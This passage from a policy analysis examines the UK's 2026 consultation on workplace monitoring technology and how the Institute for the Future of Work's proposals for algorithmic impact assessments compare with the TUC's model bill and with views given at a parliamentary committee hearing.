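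Evidence on how widely these tools are used is poor, which gives ministers some reason to gather more. A 2025 survey of managers found that a third of organisations monitored employees' digital activity, while other estimates range from 20 to 85 per cent. Ministers are also keen not to slow employers down, and the foreword repeats the Chancellor's ambition for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

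Officials set out eight principles of good practice:

1. **Purpose and rationale:** employers explain what problem the technology is meant to solve.
2. **Transparency and understanding:** workers learn what data the employer collects and how it may affect decisions about them.
3. **Worker engagement and voice:** employers involve workers, unions or elected representatives when they introduce a system or rely on it for significant decisions.
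4. **Fairness and equality:** employers check for biased data and discriminatory results.
5. **Necessity, proportionality and privacy:** they consider less intrusive methods.
6. **Human oversight and accountability:** managers understand the system, and workers can challenge its results.
7. **Dignity and wellbeing:** employers monitor and reduce risks to health and to workers' rights.
8. **Accuracy, reliability and review:** they keep checking that the system works and is still needed.

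An employer that followed all eight would do much of what IFOW wants from an impact assessment. Under fairness, officials give the example of reviewing whether performance scores disadvantage groups such as part-time staff, then making adjustments where appropriate. Under wellbeing, they suggest regular forums where staff representatives review the effects on workload, stress and autonomy. These are very similar to the workplace forum in IFOW's voluntary guidance, but joint committees of managers and staff are much older than IFOW, and the main text does not name the institute. Its links and references include the conciliation service Acas, the polling firm Gallup, the Prospect union and the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

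The principles would not bind anyone on their own. The government offers three ways to support them and says it has no settled preference. The table shows how each would apply to the retailer.

| | Statutory code of practice (Option A) | Duty to consult and negotiate (Option B) | Non-statutory guidance (Option C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it discuss the software with staff first? | No, but the code would expect it to | Yes, with a union or elected representatives | No |
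| Must it check which staff lose hours? | No, but the code would treat this as good practice | Only if the duty specified it, though staff could raise the question | No |
| Must it change the scoring if carers lose out? | Only if existing law requires it | Only if existing law requires it | Only if existing law requires it |
| What if it ignores the new rules? | A worker who wins a relevant tribunal claim could receive up to 25 per cent more | A tribunal could penalise the failure to consult | No new consequence |
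| Does it need a new Act? | No, though Parliament must bring the code into force | Yes | No |

The 25 per cent adjustment is weaker than it sounds, because ignoring the code costs an employer nothing unless someone wins a claim. Suppose a carer wins £8,000 for indirect sex discrimination. If the tribunal decides that the retailer unreasonably ignored the code, it could add up to £2,000. But she would find it hard to win without evidence of how her colleagues' hours changed. Officials accept that the adjustment's effect could be limited, and that people without full employee status, who can bring fewer kinds of claim, may benefit less.

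Option B comes closest to Labour's promise, and to the right to consultation that a select committee recommended in 2023. It would let the carers' representatives question the scoring before launch. Officials concede that current law requires consultation only in limited circumstances, which undercuts what Camrose told the Lords in 2024. Under their outline, the employer could still go ahead without agreement and without changing anything. But they ask whether it should need agreement in specified high-risk cases, and whether an employer that skipped the process should have to suspend the technology. With both of these additions, Option B would give workers more power than IFOW's 2020 proposal, which offered them only "reasonable" involvement.

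None of the options is an algorithmic impact assessment. The document describes the existing data protection impact assessment, and one of its 68 questions is about whether employers told staff about it. Respondents could propose a broader assessment under "other options", but the government did not ask for views on one. The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that a Labour government left IFOW's central demand off the list two years after Labour's peers tried to legislate for it. The emphasis on workers' voice is welcome to IFOW, but unions have wanted it for longer.

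The consultation closed on 30 September 2026. The TUC published its response, *Make Work Pay*. The Communication Workers Union's submission, *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (CWU Eastern No5 Branch, 2026), describes monitoring in the postal, telecoms, technology and financial sectors. IFOW does not appear to have published a response. The government was still weighing its options on 3 December, when Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, reported growing fears that employers were too ready to mine their workers' personal information. If ministers choose a duty to consult, they will need to introduce another bill.

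## How unions, employers and other critics judge its approach

Published criticism that names IFOW is hard to find. This is only weak evidence of approval, because opponents of regulation have little reason to argue with such a small institute when they can argue with ministers or the TUC. Many people do disagree with IFOW's positions. Unions want more bargaining power than it has proposed, and business groups worry about the burden of new duties.

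### Ties with unions, the CIPD and think tanks

IFOW and the unions are usually allies. IFOW's *What we do* lists its support for the Prospect union's guidance on data protection. In written evidence to the Business and Trade Committee in 2026, the TUC cited IFOW case studies to argue that employers hold back their own use of AI by excluding workers from decisions about it.

The institute is also close to the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development (CIPD), the professional body for human resources managers. In a blog post, the institute reported that the CIPD's Wilson Wong said businesses were "crying out for clear red lines". Some employers might therefore welcome regulation, although this is the institute's account of one person's view. The CIPD also joined the taskforce behind the TUC's model bill. Its head of policy said the CIPD wanted to inform any future legislation, according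 to HR magazine's *TUC launches AI taskforce to safeguard workers’ rights*, but that falls short of supporting a new law.

IFOW brings several such bodies together in its Regulator Plus Forum. IFOW's *Our Networks* describes the forum as a way to engage "worker representative organisations", among others. However, none of the nine members it lists is a union, which is odd for an institute that wants workers involved at every stage. The members include the CIPD, the Chartered Management Institute and Acas.

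Among think tanks, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) has done the most closely related work. IPPR's *Negotiating the future of work* argues that workers need a meaningful say over surveillance. IFOW fellow Joe Atkinson is one of its two authors. According to HRreview's *Black employees face higher risk of surveillance at work, report shows*, IPPR wanted consultation rights modelled on redundancy law and wanted surveillance made a statutory subject of collective bargaining. An IPPR researcher told The Independent that a right to negotiate would imply a right to challenge surveillance workers thought excessive.

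IFOW's 2020 proposal would have let a union demand an explanation of a retailer's shift software, while IPPR's would let the union bargain over it. Bargaining is the stronger right where a union has members and recognition, but the TUC says collective bargaining covers only 13 per cent of private sector workers. The rest would depend on consultation rights.

### The TUC's model bill

In *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, the barristers Allen and Masters built the TUC's proposal around a Workplace AI Risk Assessment, which an employer would have to complete before using AI to make or support high-risk decisions about workers. This is close to IFOW's idea, but the two schemes differ in who can enforce them.

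| | IFOW's proposal (2020) | TUC's model bill (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the assessment? | A risk threshold judged in context | Decisions that could have legal or similarly significant effects; a schedule lists decisions that count unless the employer proves otherwise |
| What does it cover? | Effects on equality | Risks to equality, health and safety, data protection and human rights |
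| What part do workers play? | Reasonable involvement, and a group right to an explanation | Direct consultation, plus consultation with unions at least a month beforehand and every year after |
| Who has duties? | Employers and suppliers | Employers and their agents |
| Who enforces it? | Regulators, who could suspend the software | Workers, through employment tribunals |

The TUC would also ban emotion recognition technology in high-risk decisions where it may harm workers, and give people a right to have a human reconsider such decisions. In the invented example, the bill would help the carers most by requiring the retailer to prove that its scoring was not discriminatory. The union could also obtain the data the retailer held on its members. But an employer that bought its software, did not modify it and audited it thoroughly before use would have a defence, so a careful retailer might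 defeat the carer's claim even though she had lost hours.

IFOW contributed to the bill as one of many advisers. The TUC's *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*, the press release that launched the bill in April 2024, lists the institute among the stakeholders who advised the taskforce. The bill's introduction does not include IFOW in its list of advisers, but that list is not presented as complete. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* records that the centre's director, Gina Neff, co-chaired the advisory committee, which met three times. Neff is now an IFOW trustee, according to IFOW's *The team*, which does not give the date she joined. These sources do not show which clauses, if any, came from IFOW.

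Anna Thomas endorsed the TUC's bill at its launch. She singled out collective access to data and a duty to assess systems throughout their life, which both resemble parts of IFOW's 2020 plan. Allen and Masters said that countless commentators had called for controls on AI at work but nobody else had done the "heavy-lifting" of drafting a law. This was a little unfair, since Labour's peers had debated Amendment 104A only weeks earlier, but the TUC's text was much more comprehensive.

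IFOW says its research "shaped" Lord Clement-Jones's contribution to the Employment Rights Bill debate in June 2025, and that the "Workplace AI Risk and Impact Assessments" he proposed build on its Good Work Charter and the Pissarides Review. But a year earlier the TUC had published a scheme with almost the same name that included the yearly reassessment later found in his July amendment. He probably drew on both organisations, and since IFOW had advised the TUC, it is hard to divide the credit.

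### The hearing of 8 July 2026

The disagreements were clearest at the Business and Trade Committee, where IFOW and the TUC gave evidence on the same panel. Justin Madders asked whether existing regulation could cope with algorithms that filter job applicants, hand out tasks and set pay.

Adam Cantwell-Corn, who leads the TUC's policy on AI, wanted legislation to set minimum standards because employers who treat staff well "get undercut by the ones who do not". He gave the example of a logistics company competing with rivals that use technology to squeeze more out of their workers. He also wanted to ban the algorithms that gig economy platforms use to set pay, which can offer different drivers different rates for the same job.

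Thomas agreed that there were gaps between the Employment Rights Act and data law. She suggested that "perhaps" the answer was an overarching law, based on principles and built up over time, alongside existing rules and guidance for particular sectors. It would require more information sharing and consultation, from the companies that develop AI through to the workplace. Earlier in the session she had asked for guidance, support and incentives to reward employers who involved their workers. She did not call for a ban on algorithmic pay or mention impact assessments, which have been the core of IFOW's proposals since 2020.

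Even IFOW's close collaborators do not necessarily share its support for new legislation. Baroness Lane-Fox chaired the London taskforce for which IFOW led the research, but she wanted the government to make better use of the rules it already had. She had recently stepped down as president of the British Chambers of Commerce, and imagined a small business owner telling MPs, "No, don't make us do more stuff". But she thought employers should be open about how their algorithms worked, and called this "low-hanging fruit".

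Cantwell-Corn's point about undercutting is a serious problem for a policy of guidance and incentives, because a firm that makes money by driving its staff harder will not give that up for a modest reward. Lane-Fox's concern is easier to meet. The TUC's bill would let ministers exempt the smallest businesses or relax the rules for them. IFOW's 2020 briefing left open whether those businesses should be treated differently.

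The Business and Trade Committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told the witnesses that they had changed how he thought about several questions, and that MPs would write their report over the summer. In early November the inquiry's page still listed no report. On 18 November the committee, now renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but this came from a separate inquiry into AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps in the law on the most powerful AI models, such as the lack of any power to halt their release. There is therefore no way yet to tell what the committee took from IFOW on work.

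### Could impact assessments become paperwork?

None of the four witnesses offered evidence on whether impact assessments change employers' conduct. British evidence will take time, because no employer is known to have completed IFOW's voluntary version. The closest existing comparison is the data protection impact assessment, for which employers must seek workers' views "where appropriate". Yet Cantwell-Corn said that 80 per cent of workers surveyed by the Communication Workers Union had never been told about AI being used in their workplaces. The figure comes from a union, and some of those workers may be in workplaces that don't use AI, but it does not suggest that data protection assessments give workers much of a say.

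One of the TUC's examples shows what an assessment might fail to change. Cantwell-Corn said British Gas was about to make 500 call-centre workers redundant because customers were using chatbots. The remaining staff were getting the angriest customers and the hardest problems. When they asked for higher pay to reflect this, he said, the company refused to discuss it. An assessment could have predicted the harder calls, but a duty to adjust the software would not have made the company negotiate over wages.

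The other example is Uber. The TUC's written evidence cites an Oxford study which found that drivers' hourly income fell from over £22 to just over £19, before costs, after Uber introduced algorithmic pricing in 2023. The study's lead author, Reuben Binns, is an IFOW senior research fellow. If a company profits from an algorithm because it lowers pay, documenting the effect will not persuade the company to stop. That would take a rule about the resulting pay, or workers with enough power to resist the algorithm.

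In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights raised a different problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It said that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often badly placed to spot the risks. This criticism applies more to Amendment 104A than to IFOW's original plan, which also put duties on suppliers. The committee also wants a new AI regulator, whereas IFOW proposed a forum of existing regulators.

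IFOW's answer to the criticism that assessments are just paperwork is a duty to act on the findings, which it proposed in 2020. Elsewhere, it has asked at minimum that companies "pause and consider" how a new system could affect workers, without requiring them to act on what they find. The TUC evidently thinks assessments are useful, since it put one at the centre of its own bill, but it wants them backed by bargaining and tribunals.

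### Does involving workers improve results?

IFOW argues that employers get more from technology when they involve their staff. Thomas told the committee that the Pissarides Review had surveyed, as she recalled, about 2,000 firms and found "high-involvement management" to be neglected but important. She called it a mediating factor, meaning that it helps explain why some firms get better results than others.

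She also described eight case studies of responsible AI adoption that IFOW had carried out with the CIPD for Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. They covered the public sector and several types of firm, including small ones. There were "pockets of good practice", but none of the organisations systematically involved workers in all the areas that IFOW thinks matter: the tools, the design of jobs, skills, career paths and the support available. The studies can therefore show that partial involvement is feasible, but not that full involvement works, because none of the organisations had tried it.

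The economist Carl-Benedikt Frey gave the best independent support for IFOW's case. He said the most productive firms during the computer revolution tended to be those that let people at lower levels make decisions, because a new technology requires experiments and its users are best placed to run them. He saw a similar pattern in how quickly firms were adopting AI, but warned MPs that adoption rates matter less than what firms use AI for. His evidence supports only part of IFOW's case, because letting staff experiment is different from consulting their union before buying a system.

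The effects of involving workers are also hard to separate from those of good management in general. Cantwell-Corn said the best uses of AI occur in organisations that are already fair and effective, and Lane-Fox said much the same. If so, well-run firms may both consult their workers and do well from technology, without one causing the other. Choosing a tool also doesn't protect people from its effects. The TUC cites a University of California study of a technology company whose employees took up AI voluntarily, then worked faster, took on more tasks and spread their work over more of the day.

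IFOW replies that workers must also be involved in redesigning jobs, and that government should encourage this with guidance and incentives. This is plausible for office work, where staff know things about their tasks that managers do not. It offers little to taxi drivers facing driverless cars because, as Cantwell-Corn pointed out, the cars' operators do not need the drivers' cooperation. Thomas agreed that the country was not ready for that change and that drivers lacked clear routes into other work. Involving drivers would not make the cars run any better, so the case for giving them a say, or compensation, has to rest on fairness.

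### Does closeness to government compromise it?

No published critic appears to have accused IFOW of losing its independence, but the question arises because it runs a parliamentary group, has taken a grant from a regulator and has a director on a government expert panel. Madders thought the parliamentary group relevant enough to declare before he questioned Thomas, who went on to describe IFOW as "an independent research and development institute".

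IFOW's views can appear to have more independent support than they do. Parliament's science office, which briefs MPs and peers, published a briefing on AI and employment that cited IFOW's work, including a survey of 5,000 workers which found that AI made work more intense. IFOW says it also contributed to the briefing and reviewed it. Outside review is normal for such work, but it means the briefing is not independent confirmation of IFOW's findings.

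Two peers with links to IFOW also questioned ministers in the House of Lords. Lord Knight, who co-chairs the parliamentary group, tabled a question about the government's plans to regulate AI. Lord Hannett, who had served on the review that led to IFOW's creation and whom IFOW had briefed, asked a follow-up about jobs.

The other risk is that access makes an institute cautious. Thomas's suggestions in July 2026 were vaguer than the statute IFOW proposed in 2020, and they came six months after the announcement of her colleague's seat on the panel. But one spoken answer is weak evidence of a change in policy, and she may have judged that a Labour government which had twice passed over the duty would not accept it now. The TUC is also represented on the government's AI and the Future of Work Unit, by Prospect's general secretary, Mike Clancy, but the TUC's witness still asked for new laws and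 a ban.

IFOW argues in its defence that good regulation needs cross-party agreement and that the institute supports parliamentarians from all parties. It is also fairly open about its connections, and its own website is the source for most of those described here.
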